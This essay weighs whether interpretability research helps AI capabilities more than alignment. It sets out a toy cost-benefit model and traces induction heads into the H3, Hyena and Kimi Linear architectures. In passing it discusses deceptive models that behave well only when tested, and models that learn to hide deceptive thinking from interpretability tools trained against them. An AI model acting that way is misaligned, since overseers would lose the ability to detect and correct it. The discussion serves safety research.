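Soares's clearest example of parallel work closely resembles interpretability research. He imagines many people studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools until they understand how it thinks. He later described interpretability as some of the best research that many people can approach incrementally. By his own account, then, much interpretability research belongs to the 900 person-years that aren't the bottleneck.

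But someone has to develop the tools before many people can apply them. Another commenter suggested that this work may be serial, because researchers must first work out how to interpret a transformer (the network design behind most chatbots) at all. The history of the field supports this. Researchers tried to explain individual neurons, ran into superposition, and only then turned to sparse autoencoders. More people could have applied each method to more networks, but it is hard to see how they could have skipped the earlier steps.

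Labelling the parts of a network can therefore mostly be done in parallel, while working out what kinds of parts to look for is much more serial. Soares's reasoning could justify some spillover from the search for better concepts, but this search is also the research most likely to give engineers new ideas, as the example of superposition suggests.

### What happens if interpretability goes well

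In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) wrote that he had publicly supported interpretability research for years and still did. He wanted the field to grow, and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought people who want researchers to keep AI insights private should worry about openly published capabilities work long before they worry about interpretability. This is consistent with his toy model, because research that barely shortens the timeline uses up very little serial time, and somebody still has to do the parallel work.

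If interpretability later became good enough to make a real difference, he expected researchers to start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He thought they would need to start working more privately before then. He said he had no good solution, and that researchers would have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gave a reason to expect events in that order. He thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still very bad at explaining networks. To align a model properly and detect deception in it, people would probably need to understand language models well enough to write a program by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Engineers found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so Bushnaq doubts that these are anywhere near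 the best that the same hardware and data allow. Anyone who understood networks well enough to write such a program would probably also see how to build much better networks.

Some uses of interpretability need far less understanding than this. For example, Anthropic got a more trustworthy test of Sonnet 4.5 from a single subtraction. But the test didn't rule out deception, and Bushnaq was describing the understanding needed to do that. Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding models that deeply and reliably in the time available. If he is right, the capability gains Bushnaq fears may not come from human interpretability research either, and people should judge the field by how much partial understanding helps alignment and how much it helps capabilities.

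Bushnaq seems to have been right that there was a lot of room for improvement, since engineers have kept getting more capability from each unit of computation. It is less clear that understanding a network is a good way to improve it. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, addressed this in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, a network design partly inspired by research on induction heads. He knew of no capabilities advance credited to interpretability that had kept helping as models grew. He attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat designs that build in human insight. But he was not entirely reassured, because so few of these ideas last that each case provides little evidence, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

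Interpretability may also contribute more to capabilities as models get more expensive. A commenter on Soares's essay doubted that it would help much, because engineers could improve networks by trial and error. Others replied that each attempt costs more on a larger model. When engineers can afford fewer failed experiments, they may turn to interpretability for ideas about what to try.

Another commenter thought the spillover would be worth it anyway, because interpretability tools, like cars or software, get better as thousands of people use them and make small improvements. The commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead and everyone able to look inside their models easily than have neither. In Soares's model, a six-month loss leaves enough time if there is a year to spare but is fatal if there are only three months, unless the tools also speed up the serial work.

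### Who would use the insight?

Even if an interpretability finding could help safety and capabilities equally, far more people may be looking for ways to use it for capabilities. In the comments on the H3 case study, Garrett Baker argued that alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so he expected most dual-use findings to be used for capabilities. He concluded that interpretability as a whole was probably harmful, though he thought it could help alignment a lot.

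The number of times each field uses an interpretability finding doesn't show which field gains more. Suppose capabilities researchers produce 100 useful ideas a year and alignment researchers produce 5. A finding then leads to 10 extra ideas for capabilities and 2 for alignment. Capabilities research accounts for five out of six uses, as Baker would predict, but it has sped up by 10% and alignment research by 40%. Soares would still want to know whether the two alignment ideas helped with work that has to be done in sequence.

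Baker's other premise, that capabilities work is easier, doesn't settle the matter either. Someone replied that if a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, one more way may add nothing. A single workable approach could be extremely valuable when a goal is so hard that nobody has found a way to reach it.

This is a good objection, but capabilities improvements often add up. An engineer who already has a faster attention mechanism can still benefit from a better training method. Alignment may also need several new ideas in combination, so the first might achieve little alone. The person who raised the objection accepted that the bar for alignment could be so high that most mechanistic interpretability doesn't help. An extra insight is therefore most likely to help capabilities more than alignment if alignment is very hard, and most likely to do the reverse if researchers are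 missing only one or two ideas.

Baker also said that papers using interpretability for capabilities were better and far more numerous than those using it for alignment. The only new alignment method he could name was activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations. Chan suggested two more candidates, a similar method that researchers had developed independently at about the same time and an attempt to edit the facts stored in a model. He also thought it unfair to judge exploratory research by how many alignment methods it had produced so far. Anthropic's later subtraction on Sonnet 4.5 is another example for Chan's side.

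Baker attributed the imbalance more specifically to how broadly researchers explore. Anthropic's early work on transformers explored how the whole architecture functions, while activation addition came from an attempt to understand models' values. If most of the easy discoveries about networks are useful for capabilities, researchers who explore broadly will mostly make those. He therefore objected mainly to unfocused work that researchers publish openly.

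He also thought the balance depended on how soon AGI arrives. He expected solving superposition to bring many alignment benefits in the short term, but to do more harm than good if AGI was further away. Shorter timelines therefore weaken Baker's case against this research, even though they leave less time to recover from any acceleration.

### Harm from overconfidence and from easy measurement

An August 2023 critique of interpretability by a teacher of AI safety gives another reason to expect capabilities to benefit more, which is that engineers can measure capabilities much more easily than safety. If an insight suggests a way to make a network cheaper to run, they can try it and check whether the network still performs as well. But they may have no reliable examples of deception for testing a detection method based on the same insight. This would make capabilities uses easier to develop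 even if as many people worked on safety as on capabilities.

The critique also describes how interpretability research could do harm without making AI more capable, because researchers may think they understand a model when they don't. For example, many methods highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image-recognition network to its answer, but later tests found that most of these methods were generally misleading. A developer who relied on a similarly unreliable check could release a dangerous model. The author also suspected that some safety research mainly helps large companies make their capabilities work look respectable.

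We also have to weigh this against what else the researchers could be doing. At one advanced training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. The author would have preferred more of these people to work on governance and on slowing AI down, and thought that anyone listing interpretability's benefits should explain why they outweigh the harm.

There is some tension in this position, because most of the critique argues that interpretability is not much use for safety. In a similar discussion under the H3 case study, Chan said that anyone so pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability should also doubt its power to improve capabilities. Part of the difference can be explained by the fact that capability gains are easy to measure. A vague or partly wrong idea may still lead an engineer to a design that scores well, while an auditor who relies on the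 same idea could miss something important. But it would still be surprising if interpretability greatly improved capabilities and did nothing for safety.

### Later versions of the argument

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) worried most about AI systems that can interpret themselves. GPT-4 had already helped researchers explain neurons in GPT-2. A model that could explain its own neurons and write good code might use what it learned to improve itself, perhaps faster than people could follow. This would be a much larger spillover than a few better architectures. It would also weaken Baker's argument about numbers, because the number of human capabilities researchers would matter less.

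Their main example of an insight that had already improved capabilities, DeepMind's Chinchilla work, is less convincing. It shows that understanding can speed up AI, but it isn't interpretability research. DeepMind's researchers found a better balance between the size of a language model and the amount of text used to train it by comparing the performance of many models, and they didn't need to know what was happening inside any of them.

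Mckernon and Shovelain also said their concern would mostly disappear if somebody was going to deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what. People would then need interpretability to see what the AI was doing, and worrying about further acceleration might be pointless.

*Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* (2025), by a software engineer from outside the field, again predicts that mechanistic interpretability will speed up capabilities more than safety. The author had imagined it leading to better algorithms, but several researchers said it wouldn't happen that way. The author was unsure whether they were right or the field was just too young.

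The essay's more original suggestion is that interpretability could help capabilities early on and hold them back later. A child learning arithmetic gets more answers right by writing out each step, but doing so slows an adult down. Similarly, developers might use interpretability to improve their models up to about human level and then abandon readable designs because they limit performance too much. Interpretability would already have improved capabilities by then, and overseers would lose it when they needed it most. This goes further than Olah's worry that networks' concepts will become alien to people, because developers would have a reason to make their models harder to read.

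Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks time is short, but he wants interpretability to move faster. He thinks people need to understand the inner workings of AI models much better than they do now, and hopes they will before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. If reliable interpretability takes a long time to develop, starting late could do as much harm as losing time to spillover.

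## How the cost of spillover changes with the difficulty of alignment

Soares fears that alignment researchers will run out of time, while Amodei fears that interpretability will arrive too late. Both could be right. A simple model shows how the difficulty of alignment affects which danger is greater.

### A formula for the trade

Take a large programme of interpretability research, such as several years of the whole field's work. Let b be the number of percentage points it adds to the chance that people come through the arrival of very capable AI safely, leaving aside any effect on timing. Let s be the timeline shortening in months, and let v be the number of percentage points that each lost month takes off that chance. Then

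net effect = b − s·v

If the programme would raise the chance of success from 50% to 56%, b is 6. If it also brings dangerous AI three months closer, and each lost month lowers that chance by half a percentage point (v = 0.5), the loss is 1.5 points and the net gain is 4.5 points. The programme would break even if it brought dangerous AI b/v months closer, which is 12 months in this case. This is Christiano's trade-off with v in place of his exchange rate X, except that v can differ from one world to another.

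The table applies the formula to four worlds. Nobody has measured b or v, so the numbers are purely illustrative.

| World | Gain b (points) | Loss per month v (points) | Break-even b/v | Net effect if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.05 | 20 months | +0.85 |
| Intermediate | 6 | 0.5 | 12 months | +4.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 2 months | −0.5 |
| Nearly impossible | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 months | +0.07 |

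Interpretability research helps most if alignment is of intermediate difficulty. If alignment is hard, losing a month does just as much harm, but interpretability provides much less of what is still needed to solve it, so research that shortens timelines by three months does more harm than good. If alignment is easy or nearly impossible, neither the research nor a lost month makes much difference.

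Spillover therefore does the most harm when success is uncertain enough for time to matter, so the harm doesn't rise steadily with the difficulty of alignment. Similarly, in Soares's model, lost time is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived soon after the serial work was finished.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, and finds a similar pattern. If safety research reduces the risk very quickly, they need only a short wait. If it reduces the risk very slowly, waiting gains them little while people go on dying of other causes. The longest waits make sense when progress is intermediate to slow. But if the risk starts extremely high and research hardly reduces it, then in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch. This exception also applies to the nearly impossible world in the table,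 where one extra month is worth almost nothing but a permanent halt could be worth a great deal.

The break-even shortening is also the number of months of everybody's work that the interpretability programme can replace. If alignment required a fixed total amount of research, being close to that total would raise b and v by the same proportion, and the break-even would be the same in every world. It falls from 12 months to 2 in the table only because I assumed that interpretability is a poor substitute for time in the hard world, as it would be if the bottleneck were Soares's serial research. A larger b would suit someone who expects interpretability to produce the theory of generalisation needed at level 8 of the ten-level scale. With a b of 6, the hard world's break-even is also 12 months.

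### Not knowing which world is real

To judge the programme without knowing the true difficulty, we can weight each world's net effect by its probability. Someone who gives the easy, intermediate and hard worlds probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% gets

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) ≈ +2.4 points

Nearly all of this comes from the intermediate world. A pessimist who gives the easy world a probability of 5%, the intermediate world 15% and the hard world 80% still gets about +0.3, because the large gain in the unlikely intermediate world slightly outweighs the small loss in the likely hard one. If the ratio of the easy world's probability to the intermediate world's stays the same, the programme would do more harm than good in expectation only if the hard world's probability were above about 88%.

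But the pessimist's total falls to about −0.3 if interpretability adds only 0.2 points in the hard world rather than 1. Two people who agree that alignment is probably very hard, and agree on the size of the spillover, could still disagree about whether to fund the research because their estimates of this benefit differ by less than one percentage point, a difference neither can measure. For the more optimistic person, the same change lowers the total only from 2.4 to about 2.2.

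Hubinger treats the good behaviour of current models as weak evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and it isn't a strong reason to change the weights. Suppose the probability of seeing models this well behaved is 90% in the easy world, 80% in the intermediate world and 60% in the hard one. Bayes' rule then moves the first set of weights from 30/50/20 to about 34/51/15, and the net effect rises only from 2.4 to 2.5. To move the weights much further, we would need evidence that is much more likely in some worlds than in others, and interpretability might provide some.

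### From a faster field to lost months

People usually estimate spillover as a percentage by which AI progress speeds up, so we need to convert it into months. Suppose dangerous capabilities are H months away at the current pace, and the research makes progress faster by a fraction r for the whole period. The same work now takes H/(1 + r) months, so the shortening is

s = H·r/(1 + r)

If H is 60 months, a 1% speed-up shortens it by about 0.6 months. To reach break-even, the speed-up would have to be about 3.4% in the hard world (two months), 25% in the intermediate world (12 months), and 50% in the easy world (20 months).

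The three-month shortening in the table equals a speed-up of about 5.3%, more than five times Christiano's upper estimate for all safety research combined. If his estimate is right, the shortening is at most 0.6 months, and the net effect is at least +0.7 even in the hard world. With the lower b of 0.2, that minimum falls to −0.1. So if spillover is small, the argument depends much less on how hard alignment is, unless interpretability is nearly useless in hard worlds.

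A given speed-up brings dangerous AI forward by less time when timelines are shorter. If dangerous AI is only two years away, a 1% speed-up brings it forward by about a week, and it would take a speed-up of about 9% to bring it forward by two months. But losing a month may do more damage when so few are left. The formula assumes that the speed-up starts now. A discovery that makes progress 1% faster only during the final year would bring dangerous AI forward by less than four days.

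### What a month is worth

The value of v is harder to estimate, but one set of forecasts allows a rough check. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated how likely AI is to take over under plans that require different amounts of political will. He put the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the difference of 68 percentage points by 120 months gives about 0.57 points a month, close to the 0.5 in the table.

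This figure probably overstates the average value of time alone, because the ten-year plan also has far more money and cooperation. But the value of a particular month can differ greatly from the average. Under one of Greenblatt's intermediate plans, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months over its rivals and uses it to reduce the risk. Losing three months would be serious if the lead were nine months and would eliminate a lead of two.

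The harm from spillover therefore depends on which months it removes. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at a more ordinary pace and then a long period of very slow progress. On these assumptions, a small change in the length of the pause between building AGI and deploying it probably matters more than an equally small change in when AGI arrives. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner and then pause.

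If that is right, a spillover that brings AGI three months closer without affecting the pause could be much less harmful than it appears in the table. Helping the leader's rivals catch up could be worse, because a company with no lead may feel unable to pause. Bostrom's schedule is also an assumption about how research will go, and it would be badly wrong if the missing ideas take decades to develop or if AGI is too dangerous to study.

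### When interpretability falls short

So far, b has been positive in every world. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives a reason to doubt this. A technique that works as intended but isn't enough for the true level of difficulty makes a system look aligned in the short term. Many techniques also make the system more useful. At best, work on an insufficient technique takes effort away from better research, and at worst it advances capabilities while hiding the remaining misalignment.

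The essay uses this to explain why safety researchers so often accuse each other of doing capabilities work. Someone who thinks human feedback is enough sees research on it as alignment, while someone who thinks the true level is 7 sees it as a way to make dangerous products pleasant to use. As the essay puts it, "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". Nobody can be sure which description is correct because the true level is unknown.

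In the formula, hiding a problem reduces b directly. Suppose that in the hard world, a reassuring interpretability result makes developers two percentage points more likely to release a system that causes a catastrophe. Subtracting this from the gain of one point leaves b at −1. The research would then do harm even if it had no spillover.

How far the claim applies to interpretability depends on how people use it. RLHF changes how a model behaves, so it can remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing the cause. Auditors examine the model without changing it, and if they find deception and the developer holds the system back, they have exposed a problem rather than hidden it. But an audit may find nothing because the tools are too weak, and the developer may take that as proof of safety.

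Using interpretability tools during training is riskier. If developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects deceptive thinking, the model may learn to be honest or, as at level 7, to deceive in a way the tool can't detect. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Nanda was sceptical about using the tools in training for this reason but much keener on auditing finished models. A model that is audited only after training has had no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so even a very sophisticated deceiver might be easy to catch. He compared this to having aliens read his mind, since he wouldn't know how to think deceptively without their noticing.

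Others in a discussion group he ran took the opposite view. A model that realised people were scanning its thoughts might be able to rely on habits that lead to harmful actions without thinking deceptively at the time. They thought it could be better to use the tools early in training, while the model was still bad at deceiving, so that it never became good at it. If they are right, refusing to train against interpretability tools would also have a downside.

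A technique that isn't enough by itself may still be a step towards one that is. Overseers can't watch for suspicious computation until somebody works out how to recognise it, and researchers who study contained but dangerous systems at level 7 would need tools from level 6. The case against working on such a technique is strongest when companies would develop it anyway and no technique for harder levels depends on it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* concludes that uncertainty about the true level weakens the argument that such research does more harm than good, because it still helps in some worlds.

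### Safer-looking systems may come out sooner

The formula also assumes that a safety gain makes the eventual release safer. Developers may instead use some or all of the gain to release sooner. Suppose a company releases each system as soon as it estimates the risk of disaster at 5%. If interpretability reduces the risk from 8% to 5%, the company releases the system immediately instead of waiting for other research to lower the risk. People get the system earlier, but at the same 5% risk. If competition sets the release date and the company would have released the system at 8%, interpretability makes the release safer by three percentage points.

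Spillover is most dangerous if alignment is very hard, a company's leaders don't realise it, and systems seem safe until their abilities suddenly jump. Early safety research may fix every failure that shows up in weak systems, and so make them profitable, but leave unfixed a failure that appears only in much stronger ones. Without that research, the weak systems might have misbehaved so often that nobody would have bought them or paid for their successors. If failures get gradually worse as systems improve, developers are more likely to notice them, and each bit of safety research is more likely to reduce the harm.

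Wei Dai (2025) makes a similar argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow a release while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may have little value or even be harmful, and that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

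Interpretability can speed up AI deployment or slow it down. If everybody already worries that a chatbot gives unreliable medical advice, a tool that finds and fixes the cause removes an obstacle to selling it. If researchers show that an apparently honest model is working towards a hidden goal, they give decision-makers a new reason to wait. Dai points out that the same line of research can change from helpful to harmful once a problem becomes widely understood, if more obscure problems remain. A researcher who had spent years exposing hidden goals might then do more good by moving on than by helping to remove them.

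One weakness of this argument is that people may need to solve an understandable problem before they can make progress on an obscure one. Dai acknowledges that Christiano could defend RLHF in this way, as preparation for aligning systems that people can't easily supervise. Another weakness is that leaders may not stop even for problems everybody can see. A commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems don't delay releases, solving them won't bring releases forward much.

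Despite these objections, how the results are used still matters. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of who applies its ideas and how. For interpretability, that means b depends partly on who reads the audit. The same tool may be worth several points at a company that is prepared to cancel a launch and nothing at one that has already fixed the date.

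### Evidence that could win time back

If alignment is hard, interpretability might do the most good by convincing people to stop advancing AI. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* recommends that, if alignment is very hard, interpretability tools be used to test the most advanced systems, to demonstrate the difficulty and build support for halting progress towards transformative AI. Nanda's list includes the same idea. He thought a slowdown would be much easier to coordinate if researchers could point to real models that seem aligned but are deceptive.

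A slowdown can be added to the formula. Let q be the extra chance of a slowdown because of the research and let m be its length in months. Then

net effect = b − v·(s − q·m)

If b is 1 and the spillover in the hard world is three months, the research breaks even when q·m is one month. This means it must raise the chance of a two-year slowdown by about 4 percentage points. If b is 0.2, the required increase is about 11 points. These increases are small enough that someone who expects alignment to be hard could support interpretability mainly as a source of evidence. However, the calculation treats every month of the slowdown as equally useful, and later months might be less useful.

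Bostrom's model of safety testing helps explain when such evidence is useful. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50% to 83%, while failing lowers it to about 6%. His tests can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%, but they are still worthwhile because they allow people to launch sooner when the results are good and wait when they are bad.

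A deceptive system would undermine this. If the 80% system can detect when people are testing it and behaves well during the test, it will pass almost every time, so they will learn almost nothing from a pass. Interpretability could make the test informative again by finding the deception inside the model. But Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

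The hope for a slowdown therefore relies on much the same assumption as Dai's argument, that people in charge respond to evidence about safety. If they ignore it, interpretability will neither speed up releases by solving visible problems nor delay them by exposing hidden ones. A company under pressure to launch might also accept reassuring results and dispute alarming ones, in which case interpretability would speed up its releases without delaying them.

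Good results can also weaken support for regulation. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as saying that alignment research will influence policy by affecting how tractable the problem looks. If a few impressive interpretability results persuade a government that researchers have alignment under control, q becomes negative. The government would be right to relax if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the government would be giving up the delay it most needed.

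Political support could also matter in intermediate worlds, where the problem is solvable but people may not solve it. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. Greenblatt's 7% likewise depends on international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Evidence of danger that led to more coordination or investment would raise the chance of success even if it didn't delay AI.

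Bostrom lists several risks of slowing down AI development. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capabilities could jump suddenly when it ends. And if warnings go unheeded but no disaster follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility. Presenting an ambiguous interpretability finding as proof of deception could easily cause this last problem. Researchers who hope to gain time need stronger evidence than they would need to choose their next experiment, because it has to withstand hostile scrutiny.

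### Lost time in an easy world

The table shows very little harm from lost time in the easy world because it treats misalignment as the main danger. But people can deliberately use well-aligned AI to do harm. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the risk of misuse from an aligned transformative system doesn't depend on how hard it was to align. Misuse is therefore a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy, and the essay recommends putting more resources into addressing misuse, economic disruption and international conflict in that case.

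Preparing for these problems also takes time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to solve the problems it brings. He and his co-authors worry about losing control of AI, but also that governments will have too little time to make policy and that a few companies or countries will gain too much power. His colleague Thomas Larsen wants development to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one.

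Even a small allowance for these problems makes a big difference in the easy world. Suppose each lost month does an extra 0.1 points of harm because society is less prepared. In the easy world, v triples from 0.05 to 0.15 and the break-even shortening falls from 20 months to less than 7. In the intermediate world, the break-even shortening falls from 12 months to only 10. A three-month spillover is still worth accepting in both worlds, but someone who expects alignment to be easy can no longer treat the lost time as negligible.

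The formula leaves out the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them. His basic model assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, which means a risk of dying of roughly 0.2 percentage points a month. If a launch has a 90% chance of going well, each month of delay lowers the average person's chance of living to benefit by about 0.19 points. That is more than the 0.15 points that the month would gain them in the easy world, even with the allowance for misuse. A small spillover would then be good for the average person alive today.

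The same correction makes little difference if alignment is hard. If a launch has only a 10% chance of going well, someone who dies a month before it loses only a small chance of a much longer life. The loss from each month of delay falls to about 0.02 points, while the month adds 0.5 points to the chance of success.

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work. If future generations count, a catastrophe that ends humanity is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and the case for accepting risk in order to arrive sooner becomes much weaker. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusion and calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and could benefit from the cures Bostrom describes,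 but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

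## Evidence from the design of model architectures

The harm from spillover depends on how much it shortens AI timelines, which so far has been a guess. Cases where interpretability findings changed how people build models can improve that guess. The best-documented case begins with the discovery of induction heads. Engineers turned the discovery into a test, used the test to design new kinds of network, and still use a harder version of it. One design that did well on the harder version now makes up most of the attention layers in a model that came close to the frontier in July 2026.

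To count such a case as spillover, we need to know whether the engineers credited interpretability research, whether their design reached leading models, and whether somebody would have built the same thing anyway.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model is given the text "Mrs Dalloway bought flowers. Mrs" and must predict the next token. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop. The model needs two attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A previous-token head in an early layer labels each position with the token before it. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with those labels.

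| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head | Does the label match "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | (none) | No |
| 2 | Dalloway | Mrs | Yes |
| 3 | bought | Dalloway | No |
| 4 | flowers | bought | No |
| 5 | Mrs | flowers | (current position) |

The match is at position 2, so the induction head copies "Dalloway" from there and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies these heads by showing a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads help it predict the repeat. Single-layer attention-only models don't have induction heads, because an induction head needs labels from an earlier layer.

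Olsson and her colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Across 34 models, most of it appeared during a short phase early in training, as the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models, they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary.

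*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test on slightly larger models, using artificial token sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. This supports the causal claim for small language models on an artificial task, but it doesn't show how much induction heads matter in the largest models.

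### Why engineers wanted to replace attention

An attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text twice as long takes about four times as many.

A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the new state, A determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and B determines what it adds. To generate the next token, the model needs only the latest state, however long the text is. During training, engineers can process the whole text at once with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm whose running time grows with n log n, where n is the length of the text.

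| Tokens (n) | n² | n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 million | 10,240 |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 106,496 |
| 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 1.0 million |

The table shows how the costs grow, but actual running times also depend on how well each method suits the hardware.

In 2022, state space models were still noticeably worse than attention-based models at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated what the state space models were missing.

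### How the finding became a test

Fu and his colleagues used two artificial tasks and cited Olsson's paper for the argument that these tasks capture most of in-context learning. In the induction task, a model reads a string of random tokens that contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must name the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Both tasks needed only tiny two-layer networks and 5,000 training examples, so testing an idea took very little compute.

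Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both. For example, the text might contain "a 3" and, much later, another "a". One part of H3 stores the most recent tokens, so when "3" arrives the layer can still detect that "a" came just before. A multiplication then passes "3" to a second part, which can store it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves "3". H3 does much the same work as the two attention heads, but without comparing every pair of tokens.

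The researchers then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
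| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The two layers that solved the tasks were also much better at predicting real text. But S4D had worse perplexity than Gated State Spaces despite beating it on both tasks. The tests could show that a design lacked an important ability, but they couldn't reliably rank the designs that lacked it.

H3 worked best when combined with attention. A model that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than the pure attention model. At 2.7 billion parameters, a similar hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, against 5.7 for a comparable attention model. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated up to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as an attention model. A small H3 model with no attention layers averaged only 40.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks, while an attention model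 of the same size averaged 50.8.

### Hyena and harder recall tests

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to replace attention entirely in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They cited Olsson's paper as part of the evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do, which suggested that a replacement needing less compute might be good enough. They also made the recall tests harder by using longer texts and more possible tokens. H3 had solved recall on 20 tokens but got 0.6% right on 131,000, while Hyena got 97.2%.

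A Hyena model with 355 million parameters performed as well on ordinary text as an attention model and took about 20% less computation to train. There was almost no saving for the smallest pair of models. Hyena layers ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000. Judging only by how computation grows with text length, they would have been roughly 600 and 4,000 times as fast, but attention used the hardware much more efficiently. The optimised attention was faster on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

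Both teams credited interpretability, and Poli and colleagues described their tasks as "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". The two designs come closest to the deliberate engineering that Olah hoped for in 2019, because the researchers identified a missing ability and built a part to supply it. Fu's team could write out by hand weights that let an H3 layer solve the recall task.

### What lasted

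After both papers had appeared, Lawrence Chan judged in a comment on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that no such advance had kept helping as models grew. As far as he knew, none had even contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and he thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's opinion much in either direction. The post's author was more worried about publishing interpretability research, but also thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

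Their scepticism about H3 and Hyena has held up fairly well, since the prominent hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 use other layers. But the broader type of architecture, which combines a few attention layers with many layers that have a fixed-size memory and use less compute, has done far better than Chan's comment suggests.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a model of this type from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) for every layer of full attention. KDA is a form of linear attention, which stores associations between keys and values in a fixed-size table of numbers. In the recall example, "a" would be a key and "2" its value. For each new key k and value v, the layer updates the table S in two steps:

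S′ = Diag(α)·S

S_new = S′ + β·k·(v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

In the first step, each row of the table fades at its own rate, given by α. In the second, the layer looks up the value already stored under k, which is S′ᵀk, and adds a fraction β of the new value minus the stored one. Suppose the table returns 2 for a certain key and the new value is 5. The simplest linear attention would add 5 to the table, so the next lookup would return 7 instead of 5. KDA with β = 1 and no fading adds the difference of 3, so the next lookup returns 5.

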